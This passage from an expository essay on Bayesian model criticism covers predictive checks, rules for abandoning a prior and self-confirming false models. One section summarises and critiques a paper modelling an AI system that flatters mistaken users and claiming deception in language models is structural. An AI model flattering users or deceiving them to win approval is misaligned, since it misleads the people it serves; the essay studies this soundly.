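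The two versions can disagree when the prior is bad. Suppose an agent considers every bias $b$ from 0 to 1, but with a prior proportional to $(1-b)^{49}$, so that it expects only about 2% heads. It then sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. Under the prior predictive check, 50 or more heads has a probability of about $5\times10^{-12}$. Under the posterior predictive check, the simulated counts average 34 with a standard deviation of 6, so the real count is only 2.7 standard deviations too high. After 1,000 tosses and 500 heads, the real count is only about one standard deviation too high, and the agent passes the posterior check. By then the prior has little effect on the agent's current beliefs, so an agent that cares only about those beliefs has little reason to worry about its prior.

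### Choosing the feature

The coin that repeats tails, tails, heads, heads shows how much the result of a check depends on $T$. An agent whose class contains every bias has settled on a fair coin. It can compare the 100 real tosses with what a fair coin produces on average.

| Feature | Repeating coin | Fair coin, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of heads | 50 | 50 |
| Switches between one toss and the next | 49 | 49.5 |
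| Longest run of the same face | 2 | about 7 |
| Tosses that differ from the one two places earlier | 98 | 49 |

The first two features show nothing wrong, but the last is 9.9 standard deviations too high. A feature needn't match the fault exactly to reveal it. The longest run is a more ordinary feature to check, and it also reveals the fault, because a fair coin goes 100 tosses without a run longer than two only about once in a billion tries.

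The number of switches is useless as a check here, but it works well for other coins. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (Covington and Miller, 2025) simulates 100 tosses in which each toss copies the previous one with probability 0.8 and is otherwise a fresh fair toss. Such a coin should switch only about 10 times, so counting the switches is enough to show that the tosses aren't independent.

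Analysts are often tempted to choose the feature after looking at the data. A standard example uses Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light in 1882, which follow a bell curve except for two very low readings. A textbook by Gelman and others checks the bell-curve model using the lowest reading, and the model fails. Covington and Miller object that whoever chose this feature had apparently seen the two low readings first. An analyst who hadn't seen them would have found it hard to know whether to use the lowest reading, the highest, or something else.

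### Using the same data twice

The posterior predictive check has another weakness, because the agent uses the data once to fit the model and again to test it. Suppose an agent assumes that $n$ measurements follow a bell curve with known variance $\sigma^2$ and unknown centre $\mu$. It gives $\mu$ a flat prior and chooses the sample mean $\bar{x}$ as its feature. Its posterior for $\mu$ is then a bell curve centred on $\bar{x}$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The mean of a simulated data set varies around $\mu$ with the same variance again, so

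$$\bar{x}^{\text{rep}}\mid x\;\sim\;N\!\left(\bar{x},\ \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\right),\qquad P(\bar{x}^{\text{rep}}\ge\bar{x}\mid x)=\frac12$$

The p-value is 0.5 whatever the data are, because the agent set its model's centre to the sample mean and then checked whether the two agree.

Moran and colleagues show that with a bell-curve prior for $\mu$, the p-value also approaches 0.5 as data accumulate. This happens even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that the average of the data never converges.

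In less extreme cases, which are more common, the p-values cluster around 0.5, so a true model fails a nominal 5% test less than 5% of the time, and a false one passes too often. The problem is worst for features closely tied to what the agent estimated, and for classes that can adapt to almost any data. The two-coin agent's class is so rigid that using the data twice hardly matters. By contrast, Moran and colleagues fitted regressions with 100 inputs to only 50 data points. With a very loose prior, the model fitted noise and estimated the weights badly, but the posterior predictive p-value stayed close to 0.5.

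Gelman and Shalizi defend the p-value as a posterior probability that is no harder to interpret than any other. If the agent's beliefs are right, a repeat of the experiment is as likely to give a higher mean as a lower one. They also prefer graphs to p-values, and an analyst can always check another feature of the data. Moran and colleagues grant, for example, that checking the largest measurement would show that the model does not fit the Cauchy data. This defence is reasonable for someone who explores a model by eye, but an agent that has to act automatically on a threshold needs to know how often a true model would fail the check.

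### Removing the overlap

Susie Bayarri and James Berger proposed in 2000 to remove the feature's information from the posterior before simulating. Their partial posterior divides out the probability that each hypothesis gave to the observed value $t$ of the feature:

$$P(h\mid x\setminus t)\;\propto\;\frac{P(h)\,P(x\mid h)}{P(t\mid h)}$$

This gives trustworthy p-values, but $P(t\mid h)$ can be hard to calculate, and the analyst must recalculate it for every feature. The method also fails in the bell-curve example. The sample mean contains all the information about the centre, so removing it leaves only the flat prior, which spreads its weight over an infinite range and so can't generate data.

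Another proposal is to run the same check on many simulated data sets and see how unusual the real p-value is among the simulated ones. This corrects the error rate. But Moran and colleagues point out that if the p-value is about 0.5 for both true and false models, ranking it against simulated p-values can't make it informative.

Their own remedy is the holdout predictive check. The analyst fits the model to part of the data, $x^{\text{obs}}$, and compares the simulations with the rest, $x^{\text{new}}$:

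$$p=P\!\left(T(x^{\text{rep}})\ge T(x^{\text{new}})\mid x^{\text{obs}}\right)$$

If the data in the bell-curve example really came from a bell curve, the means of the two parts would move closer together as the data grew. With Cauchy data they don't, so the check eventually rejects the bell curve almost every time. In a simulation, six quantities depended on two hidden factors, partly through curved relationships, but the model allowed only straight lines. With 1,000 observations, the holdout check rejected this model 63.2% of the time and the posterior predictive check only 12.6%. Moran and colleagues also fitted topic models, which sort words into topics, to 100,000 articles from the *New York Times*. The holdout check began to reject these models above 200 topics, which suggests they were overfitting, while the posterior predictive check accepted every model up to 1,000 topics.

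Holding data back leaves less for fitting, and it makes the p-value depend on how the analyst happened to split the data. It also does not make up for a badly chosen feature. The repeating coin gives 24 heads in its first 50 tosses and 26 in the next 50, so a check on the number of heads would not reveal a problem.

Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, arrived at the same check independently and found a limit to it. If the model gets the average of the feature right but its spread wrong, the chance of detecting the fault stops growing, however much data the analyst collects. In the bell-curve example, the sample mean is such a feature. By their formula, with unlimited data, a 5% test rejects the model about 33% of the time if the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one. If it is half the assumed one, the test rejects about once in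 11,000 tries, far less often than it would reject a true model.

They therefore suggest dividing the data into many groups, running the holdout check within each, and testing whether the resulting p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the model is true. With $N$ observations, they recommend about $N^{0.49}$ groups for well-behaved models. In simulations, they fitted a Poisson model, which describes counts whose variance equals their mean, to data with a variance 201 times the mean. With the average count as the feature, the posterior predictive check almost never detected the fault. The single-split check detected it about 90% of the time, however much data there was, while the divided check detected it every time once there was enough data.

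The divided check needs a lot of data. Li and Huggins applied it to Newcomb's 66 measurements, which make only about seven groups, and it detected no problem with the bell curve for any of the five features they used. The single split gave a p-value of 0.000 for the standard deviation, whereas the posterior predictive check gave 0.944.

How to split the data depends on what the model is for. Li and Huggins fitted a model of flight delays to 327,346 flights out of New York in 2013. The single-split p-value was 0.63 when they held out flights scattered through the year and 0.000 when they held out the later part of the year. The model might be adequate for filling gaps in the record, but it is inadequate for forecasting.

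### Uniform parametrization checks

Covington and Miller avoid the overlap without setting any data aside. They start from the fact that if the true hypothesis is drawn from the prior and the data are generated from it, then a hypothesis drawn from the agent's posterior follows the prior distribution when averaged over all such data sets. They extend this to the data by rewriting everything random in the model in terms of independent numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

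For a coin with bias $b$, each toss gets a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the toss is heads if $u\ge 1-b$. The agent can run this backwards by drawing a bias from its posterior, then giving each observed tail a random number between 0 and $1-b$ and each head a random number between $1-b$ and 1. If the model is right, the numbers should look evenly spread and independent. The two-coin agent draws a bias of 0.8, so all 50 tails get numbers below 0.2, when only about 20 of the 100 numbers should be that low.

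The analyst can test for extreme values, uneven spread, dependence between neighbours and dependence on outside variables. These tests suit almost any model, so the analyst has fewer tests to devise. The result from a single posterior draw depends partly on chance, so Covington and Miller use many draws. Because the draws all depend on the same data, they combine the p-values with a formula that allows for this dependence. On the coin that tends to copy its previous toss, the test for uneven spread gave a p-value of 0.74 and the test for dependence between neighbours gave $4.6\times10^{-6}$, so the tests correctly identified the fault. On Newcomb's measurements, the test for uneven spread gave $1.6\times10^{-4}$ without anyone having to think of checking the lowest reading.

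The default tests still miss some problems. Testing neighbouring values doesn't detect the pattern in the repeating coin's tosses, just as betting on the previous toss didn't. In another example, Covington and Miller test values two places apart, which would detect the coin's pattern at once, but the analyst still has to decide how far back to look.

### Comparing two ways of fitting

Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, replace the chosen feature with a second way of fitting the model. The ordinary posterior is the distribution $Q$ over hypotheses that minimizes

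$$-\sum_i\sum_h Q(h)\log P(x_i\mid h)+KL(Q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

The first term adds up each hypothesis's surprise, weighted by $Q$. The alternative, which they call the predictively oriented posterior, mixes the predictions first and then takes the surprise of the mixture:

$$-\sum_i\log\sum_h Q(h)P(x_i\mid h)+KL(Q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

If the class contains the truth, both versions should end up making the same predictions, so a lasting disagreement between them is a sign that it doesn't. When the truth is missing, a mixture of hypotheses may predict better than any single one, and the second version then stays spread out over several hypotheses. In Massari's example, the coin is fair and the two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.7. The ordinary posterior settles on 0.4, while the second version keeps about a third of its weight on 0.7.

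Variational gradient descent computes both versions by moving a set of sample hypotheses step by step toward a lower score. Changing one line of code switches from one version to the other, and each observation then has more influence on the hypotheses that predicted it well.

Liu and colleagues simulate datasets from the fitted model and refit both versions to each one to see how large a disagreement could arise by chance. Simulations confirmed that this test can detect misspecification, but it was too slow for their main application, reconstructing the speed of seismic waves underground from their arrival times at sensors. There they compared the two versions by eye, and could tell a correct model from one with the sensors in the wrong places.

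This test detects only faults that mixing the existing hypotheses would partly repair, so it can't help the two-coin agent. As with Massari's rule, mixing 0.8 and 0.9 is no better than using 0.8 alone, so both versions settle on 0.8 and agree.

### Finding the faulty assumption

Gelman and his colleagues used graphs to check a model of how income affects voting in the United States. They had survey responses from every state, with family income in five categories coded $x=-2$ to $2$. Their first model gave the probability of voting Republican in state $s$ as

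$$P(\text{Republican})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_s+bx)}}$$

Each state has its own $a_s$, which is high in conservative Utah and low in liberal California. The slope $b$, which measures how strongly income affects the vote, is the same in every state.

For each state, they plotted the average response in each income category alongside the fitted curve, and the curves didn't match the averages. A check on the overall Republican share in each state would probably have passed, because $a_s$ can adjust to match it. The graphs suggested that the shared slope $b$ was the problem, so they replaced it with a separate slope $b_s$ for each state. The new model showed that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states like Mississippi than in rich ones like Connecticut. Gelman and Shalizi stress that the errors had a pattern, with shallower slopes in richer states, whereas statisticians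 usually model errors as patternless noise.

After the 2008 election, even the improved model failed, especially when ethnic groups were added. The next version allowed the effect of income to follow a curve that could rise and fall.

A failed check led Gelman and Gary King to change the question in their study of redistricting. They compared how unfairly state legislatures represented the two parties before and after an election year, with and without redistricting. Their first model assumed that redistricting shifts this bias by a constant amount toward one party. A graph showed that past bias predicted later bias much more strongly when districts had not been redrawn. Redistricting mainly reduced bias in either direction, which the first model could not have revealed.

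Covington and Miller revised a model of smoking in a similar way, using 8,730 survey answers from 1,760 adolescents. Their first model gave each person a fixed tendency to smoke. In their checks, they found no dependence on sex but a strong dependence on the survey round and on whether the parents smoked, so they added both to the model. The next check showed that the personal tendencies didn't follow the assumed bell curve ($p=3.4\times10^{-7}$). They allowed for two groups of people instead, and the p-value rose to 0.78. Almost no one in one group ever smoked regularly. Covington and Miller had decided in advance to allow two rounds of criticism, with a total error rate of 20%, because repeated checking gives a true model more chances to fail.

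A failed check can mislead about which part of a model is wrong. When Covington and Miller used a prior with a mean of about 2% heads for the copying coin, the model failed all three of their tests, although it had passed the test for even spread under better priors. In a model with Cauchy noise, the estimated size of the noise can become absurd, which may make the prior for that size seem to be at fault.

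### How a model fails, and what to do next

Gelman and Shalizi already know that their models are false, because they built them, so they aren't trying to find that out. A test of whether a model is true mostly measures how much data there is. For example, if a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, the hypothesis that it is fair is false, but the expected excess of heads is only 0.2 standard deviations after 10,000 tosses. After 100 million tosses it is 20 standard deviations, but the fair-coin hypothesis is still just as useful for deciding which football team kicks off.

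They therefore recommend choosing features that would reveal the errors that matter for the intended conclusions. If a test was likely to find such an error and didn't, the conclusion becomes more credible. If the test did find one, the analyst learns what to change. The drawback for an artificial agent is that somebody has to tell it which errors matter.

Gelman and Shalizi usually repair a model by continuous model expansion, which means building a larger model that contains the old one as a special case. They apply this to rival models too. In one theory of voting, people prefer the party closest to their own position, and in another, they prefer a party on their side of an issue, the more extreme the better. Samuel Merrill compared the two using data from Norway and Sweden. Gelman and Shalizi would rather fit a model in which voters care about both than report a 40% credence in one theory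 and 60% in the other.

A model can always be expanded further. Expansion leads in the limit to very flexible nonparametric models, but Gelman and Shalizi point out that these also make assumptions. Both authors are content to stop at a smaller model that has passed the checks they care about.

### Is checking Bayesian?

Gelman and Shalizi describe their method as "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models". The simulations are ordinary Bayesian arithmetic, but they consider it non-Bayesian to reject a model because of the results without comparing it to a specific alternative.

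Other Bayesians see no need for this. Gelman and Shalizi quote a textbook by Mark Schervish, which says such tests "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". He says that anyone willing to consider distributions outside the class should enlarge the class and recalculate. In separate replies to Gelman and Shalizi, the psychologist John Kruschke and the team of Richard Morey, Jan-Willem Romeijn and Jeffrey Rouder accept that models need checking, but argue that checking can be recast as comparison with a wider class. An analyst who sees a misfit in a graph usually has a better model in mind, and can write it down and use Bayes' rule to compare the two.

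The repeating coin is a good test of this idea. Let $T$ be the number of tosses that differ from the one two places earlier, and define a family of hypotheses that favor sequences with a high $T$:

$$P_\lambda(x)\;\propto\;2^{-100}\,e^{\lambda T(x)}$$

This is a coin whose tosses each differ from the toss two places earlier with probability $r=e^\lambda/(1+e^\lambda)$, so $\lambda=0$ gives a fair coin. If all values of $r$ are equally probable beforehand, the family gives the observed sequence the same probability as the gambler's forecast did, which is higher than the fair coin's by the same very large factor. An analyst can build such a family for any feature of a fixed number of tosses, so every check of this kind has a matching comparison.

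The comparison improves on the check by taking prior credence into account. Few people would give much prior credence to a coin that favors palindromes, so the comparison explains why they shouldn't care about the palindromes that Arbital's imaginary critic found, even if the p-value looks impressive. A p-value alone also doesn't show whether any available model would do better.

But the analyst could write down this family only after thinking of $T$. In the voting and redistricting studies, graphs led the analysts to the larger models. Once the larger voting model exists, a Bayesian can estimate how much the slopes vary between states, treating the old model as the case where they don't vary. How much credence the new model deserves is a separate problem. The comparison is still within a class of models, and the new class may be inadequate too, as the 2008 election showed. The analyst therefore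 has to check again, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine when to do so.

Kruschke and the others seem right about what to do once an agent has an alternative model, and Gelman and Shalizi seem right that it may need to distrust its class of models before then. Gelman and Shalizi's best example is physics around 1900. Newtonian theory couldn't account for the orbit of Mercury, the photoelectric effect or the stability of charged matter, and it was clear that physics had to change. Physicists couldn't have learned this by comparing Newtonian physics with a wider class of theories, because nobody could yet say what the alternatives predicted.

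## Rules for when to give up a prior

The physicists of 1900 kept using Newtonian theory where it worked, because they had nothing better. Any agent that finds its hypotheses don't fit the data faces a similar decision. It can keep them, switch to others, or stop relying on any of them, and a failed check does not determine which it should do. Economists have studied this decision because people seem to make it too, for example when investors abandon a way of thinking after a crash.

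### Ortoleva's rule

Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes an investor who relies on one economic model, although she can think of others. She updates by Bayes' rule as long as the news is roughly what she expected. After a financial crisis that was very improbable under her model, she suspects that she started with the wrong one and reconsiders the others.

In Ortoleva's rule, a prior $\pi$ is one complete probability distribution over everything the agent might learn. It can be a single hypothesis or a whole class averaged with the agent's weights. The agent also has a prior over priors, $\rho$, which gives each available prior a probability, and a threshold $\epsilon$. It proceeds as follows:

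1. Before any news, it adopts the prior with the highest $\rho$ and ignores the rest.
2. It learns that an event $A$ has happened. If $\pi(A)>\epsilon$, it keeps $\pi$ and conditions it on $A$ by Bayes' rule.
3. If $\pi(A)\le\epsilon$, it rejects $\pi$, goes back to $\rho$, and multiplies each prior's probability by the probability which that prior gave to $A$.
4. It adopts the prior that now has the highest probability, and conditions that one on $A$.

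An ordinary Bayesian with the same $\rho$ would average all the priors from the start. Ortoleva suggests several reasons for using only one, such as the effort of working out what each model predicts and the risk that complicated theories fit noise.

Suppose the two-coin agent uses this rule with a threshold of 0.05. It gives probability 0.9 to its original prior, which puts half its weight on 0.8 and half on 0.9, and probability 0.1 to a second prior, in which all biases are equally probable. It then sees all 100 tosses at once. Under the first prior, that sequence had a probability of $8.0\times10^{-41}$, which is below the threshold, so the agent rejects that prior. Under the second, the sequence had a probability of $9.8\times10^{-32}$, so the second prior is now about 140 million times as probable as the first. The agent adopts the second prior, conditions it on the tosses, and expects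 heads half the time.

A false alarm does this agent very little harm. If the sequence had contained 80 heads, the first prior would have given it a probability of about $9\times10^{-23}$, which is also far below 0.05. The agent would have rejected the prior, compared it with the second, and adopted it again at odds of about 46 to one.

But the replacement has to come from the list in $\rho$, so Ortoleva's rule gets an agent out of a bad class only if the list already includes a better one. If the list had contained only the 0.8 and 0.9 hypotheses, as two separate priors, the agent would have rejected 0.8 after seeing 50 heads and then picked it again as the better of the two.

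### The axioms behind the rule

Ortoleva derives the rule from conditions on how an agent ranks all possible bets, both before any news and after each event it might learn. The first condition is that the agent always maximizes expected utility and that news changes its beliefs but not its tastes. The second is that the agent believes what it learns, so once it knows that $A$ has happened, it doesn't care what a bet would have paid if $A$ had not happened.

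Economists usually add dynamic consistency, which requires that learning $A$ not change which of two bets the agent prefers if the bets pay the same whenever $A$ is false. Together with the first two conditions, this implies Bayes' rule. The two-coin agent violates dynamic consistency when it changes priors. Before the first toss, it would have planned to bet on heads at toss 101, winning 1 or losing 3, even if the first 100 tosses came out as they did, but after seeing those tosses it refuses the bet.

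Ortoleva replaces dynamic consistency with dynamic coherence. Suppose the agent would be sure of $A_2$ after learning $A_1$, sure of $A_3$ after learning $A_2$, and sure of $A_1$ after learning $A_3$. Dynamic coherence requires the agent to rank bets the same way whichever of the three it learns, and likewise for longer cycles. A Bayesian satisfies this automatically for events with positive probability.

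Ortoleva proves that an agent's choices satisfy these three conditions exactly when the rule produces those choices for some utility function, $\rho$ and $\epsilon$. The threshold can be zero exactly when the choices also satisfy dynamic consistency. An agent with a threshold of zero follows Bayes' rule whenever it applies, but also has definite beliefs after an event it gave probability zero, where Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. In the 2012 version, Ortoleva uses this to study games, in which players need beliefs about moves they were certain nobody would make.

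The theory also requires that, after every event, a single prior have the highest probability under $\rho$. Otherwise an agent could give every possible prior equal probability, and the rule would be compatible with any beliefs.

None of the axioms gives a reason to choose one threshold over another, so someone designing an agent needs another basis for choosing it. An observer can infer an existing agent's threshold from its behavior. The threshold lies between the probability of the most probable event that made the agent drop its prior and that of the least probable event that didn't. This approach suits describing people, and Ortoleva wanted to explain evidence that they overreact to news they thought improbable. In a later survey, *Alternatives to Bayesian Updating* (Ortoleva, 2024), he treats people who question their initial prior separately from people who depart from Bayes' rule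 because of a bias.

### News in one piece or in many

If the two-coin agent tests each new toss against its current beliefs, it never gives up its prior. It always gives tails a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, so no toss has a probability below the threshold of 0.05. It would have rejected the same prior if it had tested all the tosses together.

Ortoleva's rule is slightly different. It defines the agent's beliefs by everything the agent has learned since the beginning, so after 100 tosses the event to test is the whole sequence, no matter how the agent learned the results. If the tosses alternate, starting with heads, the agent first rejects its prior at toss 4, when the probability of the sequence so far drops to 0.017. The original prior still ranks above the second, so the agent adopts it again. At toss 12, the second prior ranks higher and the agent switches to it.

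In *Conditional Hypothesis Testing Systems under Non-Bayesian Updating*, Luo and Qian (2022) work out what such an agent must do if it wants to test each new piece of news separately. They prove that its final beliefs need not depend on the order of the news, or on whether two pieces arrive together, as long as the pieces don't contradict each other. But the threshold has to change with what the agent has already learned. In one of their examples, it starts at 0.02 and rises to 0.6 after an unexpected event. In the alternating sequence, the two-coin agent gives the tail at toss 12 a probability of 0.19, so its threshold for that toss has to be at least 0.19. The agent also has to remember the earlier tosses, because it needs them whenever it goes back to $\rho$.

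Cripps (2018), in *Divisible Updating*, studies updating rules that give the same result however the agent divides the evidence. Massari's slow learner, which moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer, doesn't qualify. In Cripps's example of such a failure, someone who waits for a bus and updates every minute ends up with different beliefs from someone who arrives later and updates once. Cripps proves that, under a few further conditions, every qualifying rule translates the agent's credences into a second set of numbers, updates those by Bayes' rule, and translates them back. One condition is that beliefs change continuously with the evidence, and Cripps cites Ortoleva's rule as one that violates it. An agent that wants to drop a prior outright therefore needs a rule outside this family.

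Testing the whole sequence creates a different problem, because every long sequence is improbable. Even if the coin lands heads every time, the two-coin prior falls below the threshold by toss 23. From then on the agent rejects its prior whatever happens and uses whichever prior has the highest updated $\rho$. Recording only the number of heads doesn't solve this. If a coin really has an 80% chance of heads, only the counts from 76 to 84 in 100 tosses have probabilities above 0.05, so an agent that holds the true hypothesis rejects it about 26% of the time. With 1,000 tosses, even the most probable count, 800, has a probability of only 0.03. The threshold should therefore apply to something that stays moderate when the prior is right, such as a p-value or the capital of someone betting against the prior.

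### Agents that keep testing, and agents that switch

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed such a rule in 2003 for players in a repeated game. Each player has a hypothesis about how the others behave and plays a nearly optimal response to it. From time to time she samples their moves and compares the sample with her prediction. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, she drops the hypothesis and draws another at random.

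Foster and Young proved that with a small enough tolerance and large enough samples, play is close to a Nash equilibrium nearly all the time, meaning that each player's strategy is close to a best response to the others'. Hypotheses that predict play badly don't last long, while nearly correct ones usually survive many tests. The player needs no ranking of alternatives, but Ortoleva considers the lack of a recommendation for choosing the next belief a gap in their model. Random search eventually works because it covers the whole range of possible behavior, whereas the two-coin agent could draw from its own list forever without finding a fair coin. However, the search may take an extremely long time.

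In-Koo Cho and Kenneth Kasa studied a similar agent in 2015, with a central bank as one of their examples. The bank sets policy using one of several models, and its policy affects the data. It keeps re-estimating and testing the model, and picks another if the model fails. Cho and Kasa proved that as the bank gives less weight to each new observation, it comes to use one model almost all the time, the one that takes longest to fail a test on the data that arise while the bank is using it. The bank may use the other models now and then, but only briefly. A false model can outlast the others if it rarely fails on the data that arise during its own use.

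Cuimin Ba's agent compares its model's marginal likelihood with that of a rival, and switches when the ratio of the rival's to its own exceeds some threshold greater than one. If the current model's forecasts are right, this ratio is the capital of a gambler making fair bets against them, so with a threshold of 20 the agent has at most a 5% chance of ever switching by mistake. Ba proved that the agent can keep some false models against a wide range of rivals, including the true model, even with unlimited data.

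A false model survives in this way if it correctly predicts the data that the agent's own actions produce and its prior is concentrated on the hypotheses that make those predictions. A true model with a more spread-out prior can then look worse. For example, after 50 heads in 100 tosses, the fair-coin hypothesis has about eight times the marginal likelihood of the mixture over all biases, although the mixture includes the fair coin. Ba found that simple false models with firm priors can be more robust than correct ones. In one of her applications, people choose how hard to work, and overconfidence is more robust than underconfidence.

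### A false model that is never contradicted

So far, the agent's actions haven't affected how the coin lands. Suppose instead that in each round the agent chooses one of two coins to toss, and earns 1 if it lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time and coin B 90%. The agent believes that the two probabilities add up to one, so if A's is $\theta$, B's is $1-\theta$.

If the agent starts by tossing A, it soon learns that $\theta$ is 0.6. It concludes that B lands heads only 40% of the time, so it keeps tossing A and earns 0.3 less per round than it could. Its forecasts for A are exactly right, so no predictive check on these data will fail, and nobody can expect to make money by betting against them.

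Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo named this kind of situation a Berk-Nash equilibrium in 2016. It has two parts:

- The agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs.
- Its beliefs are concentrated on the hypotheses in its class with the smallest average divergence from the truth, where the average is over the data that those actions produce.

They proved that if the agent's behavior settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. The equilibrium with coin A is also self-confirming, which means that the agent's beliefs correctly predict everything it sees. Many Berk-Nash equilibria are not self-confirming, and in those a test can detect that the agent's beliefs don't fit what it sees.

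Occasional tosses of B would show the agent that its assumption about the two coins is false. Suppose it tosses B ten times and gets nine heads. A gambler who treats all biases of B as equally probable and bets against the agent's 40% forecast turns one unit into about 58. The agent expects to lose only 2 in earnings by tossing B ten times. It would learn little from these tosses by Bayes' rule alone. If it keeps tossing B in one round out of ten, its estimate of $\theta$ settles at 0.55, which fits neither coin, and it still thinks A is better. It would have to toss B in more than a fifth of all rounds to conclude that B is better.

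### Which false models persist

A Bayesian never adds a hypothesis to its class, so updating alone can't replace a false class. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study what happens if a few people do add hypotheses. In their model, each generation learns from the actions and outcomes of the one before, and models that lead to better actions spread. An equilibrium resists a new model if the old behavior survives when a small share of the population adopts that model.

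A new model can replace the old one only if it explains the equilibrium data better. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the old model already fits those data as well as any model could, so no new model can replace it. In the example with two coins, someone who gave up the assumption that the probabilities add up to one would still have no data about B, and might well keep tossing A.

A better fit isn't enough either, because it can lead to worse actions, as it did for the machine owner who bought insurance. *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models* (Massari and Newton, 2020) gives an example of how this can keep a false model in use. A coin lands heads 70% of the time, and players earn 1 for each correct guess. If everyone believes that the probability of heads is 0.9, they guess heads and earn 0.7 per toss on average. If a few also consider 0.45, they find that it fits the data better,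 start guessing tails, and earn only 0.3, so their model dies out and the 0.9 model persists.

Fudenberg and Lanzani give separate conditions for small and large changes of model. A small change adds hypotheses close to the existing ones. It can't overturn an equilibrium in which one action is strictly best under every best-fitting hypothesis, because that action stays best when beliefs change slightly. In other equilibria, people's beliefs may make several actions equally good. A small change then overturns the equilibrium through its own success only if all the actions it may lead to earn more than the old ones.

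A large change drops one assumption, such as that price and quality are independent, and keeps the rest. An equilibrium with a strictly best action survives this if the best-fitting hypotheses in the wider model lead to an action that earns less than the equilibrium action. That can happen because people overcorrect. Some equilibria therefore survive large changes but not small ones, while others survive small changes but not large ones.

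A false model can also lose indirectly. People with a new model may earn no more than people with the old one, but their actions produce data that lead the others to behave differently. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that a closed group whose members all want the same things is more likely to keep a false belief, because its members act alike and never see what other actions would bring. They cite an experiment by Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel in which people faced evidence that their model couldn't explain. Most made small adjustments and didn't arrive at the correct model.

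Massari and Newton propose judging hypotheses by what their recommended guesses earn. After each toss, their agent gives more weight to the hypotheses whose recommended guess was right. In the example, the hypothesis 0.9 gains on 0.45 by an average of 0.4 nats per toss, so the agent learns to guess heads. This works because every toss shows what either guess would have earned. An agent that only tosses coin A doesn't learn what tossing B would have earned.

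### "Epistemic Traps"

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Berk-Nash equilibrium to AI systems. Its model has the same structure as the choice between two coins. An AI system can agree with a mistaken user or correct them, and either response may win approval. The system believes that the two probabilities of approval add up to one.

Their main theorem about this model covers every combination of the true probabilities. If correcting wins approval more than half the time and agreeing less than half, the system always ends up honest. If both win approval more than half the time, either habit can persist, even when correcting wins approval more often. If both win approval less than half the time, neither habit is stable, because each makes the other look better. A system without the false assumption would choose whichever response wins approval more often. They use general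 results about long-run behavior from Esponda and Pouzo.

Xu and colleagues also claim that flattery, made-up facts and deception in real language models are "structural necessities" arising from false models of the world, and that safety is a discrete phase, not a matter of how large the rewards are. They report that the behavior of six families of language models matched the predicted boundaries in experiments.

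The theorem doesn't support such strong claims, because it assumes the false belief and so can't show that any language model has it. Training can also make a system flatter its users by rewarding flattery directly, even if the system has no beliefs about approval rates. The sharp boundary at one half depends on the assumption that the probabilities add up to one. If the system believed that they added up to 1.4, the same argument would put the boundary at 0.7. Matching behavior in experiments is some evidence for the theory, but researchers would have to rule out other explanations. The theorem does support the narrower claim that rewarding honesty more than flattery may not be enough for a system that learns about honesty only from the results of flattery.

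### Where to set the threshold

With enough data, an agent will reject almost any false class, even a useful one, such as the hypothesis that a coin is fair when it lands heads 50.1% of the time. A gambler who knows that figure gains only about two millionths of a nat per toss, but after about 1.5 million tosses she will typically have 20 times the money she started with.

The agent should therefore distinguish the strength of the evidence from the size of the misfit. The logarithm of the gambler's capital measures the strength of the evidence, and dividing it by the number of tosses gives a rough measure of the misfit. For the two-coin agent, betting on the rival with unknown bias raised this logarithm by 20 nats in 100 tosses, or 0.2 nats per toss, which is a hundred thousand times the rate for the slightly unfair coin. This rate measures only the misfit in the agent's forecasts, and how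 much harm that does depends on the decisions the agent makes.

Suppose the agent has $N$ decisions left. If the class is adequate, giving it up costs $b$ per decision, because the agent has to manage without a model. If the class is inadequate, keeping it costs $c$ per decision, and a bet against it gains $d$ nats per decision. The agent gives up the class when the bet has multiplied its stake by $1/\alpha$. A false alarm then has a probability of at most $\alpha$, and detecting an inadequate class takes about $\log(1/\alpha)/d$ decisions. Adding the costs of the two mistakes gives

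$$\alpha N b+\frac{c\,\log(1/\alpha)}{d},$$

which is smallest when $\alpha=c/(dNb)$.

Suppose the agent can accept the bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 3 on tails on each of 10,000 tosses. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, refusing costs 0.2 per toss on average. If the coin is fair, accepting costs 1 per toss on average, and betting on a fair coin against the 80% hypothesis gains an average of 0.223 nats per toss. The best $\alpha$ is then about 1 in 450, and the agent needs about 27 tosses to discover that the coin is fair. The costs of false alarms and delay add up to about 32. With $\alpha=0.05$ the total would be about 113, mostly from false alarms, and with $\alpha$ at one in a million it would be about 62, almost all from delay.

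These figures give equal weight to the two mistakes. An agent that thinks its class is probably adequate should give more weight to false alarms and choose a smaller $\alpha$. But the catch-all did not provide a probability that the class is adequate, so the agent has to use its judgment for this part of the threshold. It also has to decide in advance how large a misfit it wants to detect, since $c$ and $d$ depend on that.

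Sometimes $c$ is negative, because even a false class can do better than no model. The agent should then keep the class however much money the gambler has made, as physicists kept Newtonian mechanics for calculating the paths of projectiles. An agent can also act more cautiously as the misfit grows, rather than either trusting the class fully or giving it up.

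## Adding hypotheses after the data are in

An agent whose hypotheses have failed may think of a better one, but Bayes' rule can't give any credence to a hypothesis outside the agent's original class. To add it, the agent needs a second rule for how much credence to give the new hypothesis and which old hypotheses to take that credence from. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose such a rule and explain it with the example of a food inspector.

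### Five positive tests

The inspector visits a restaurant anonymously, orders five dishes and uses a test strip to check each one for salmonella. She assumes that the strips are always right. If the kitchen takes the precautions the law requires, each dish has a 1% chance of being infected. If it doesn't, the chance is 20%. All five dishes test positive.

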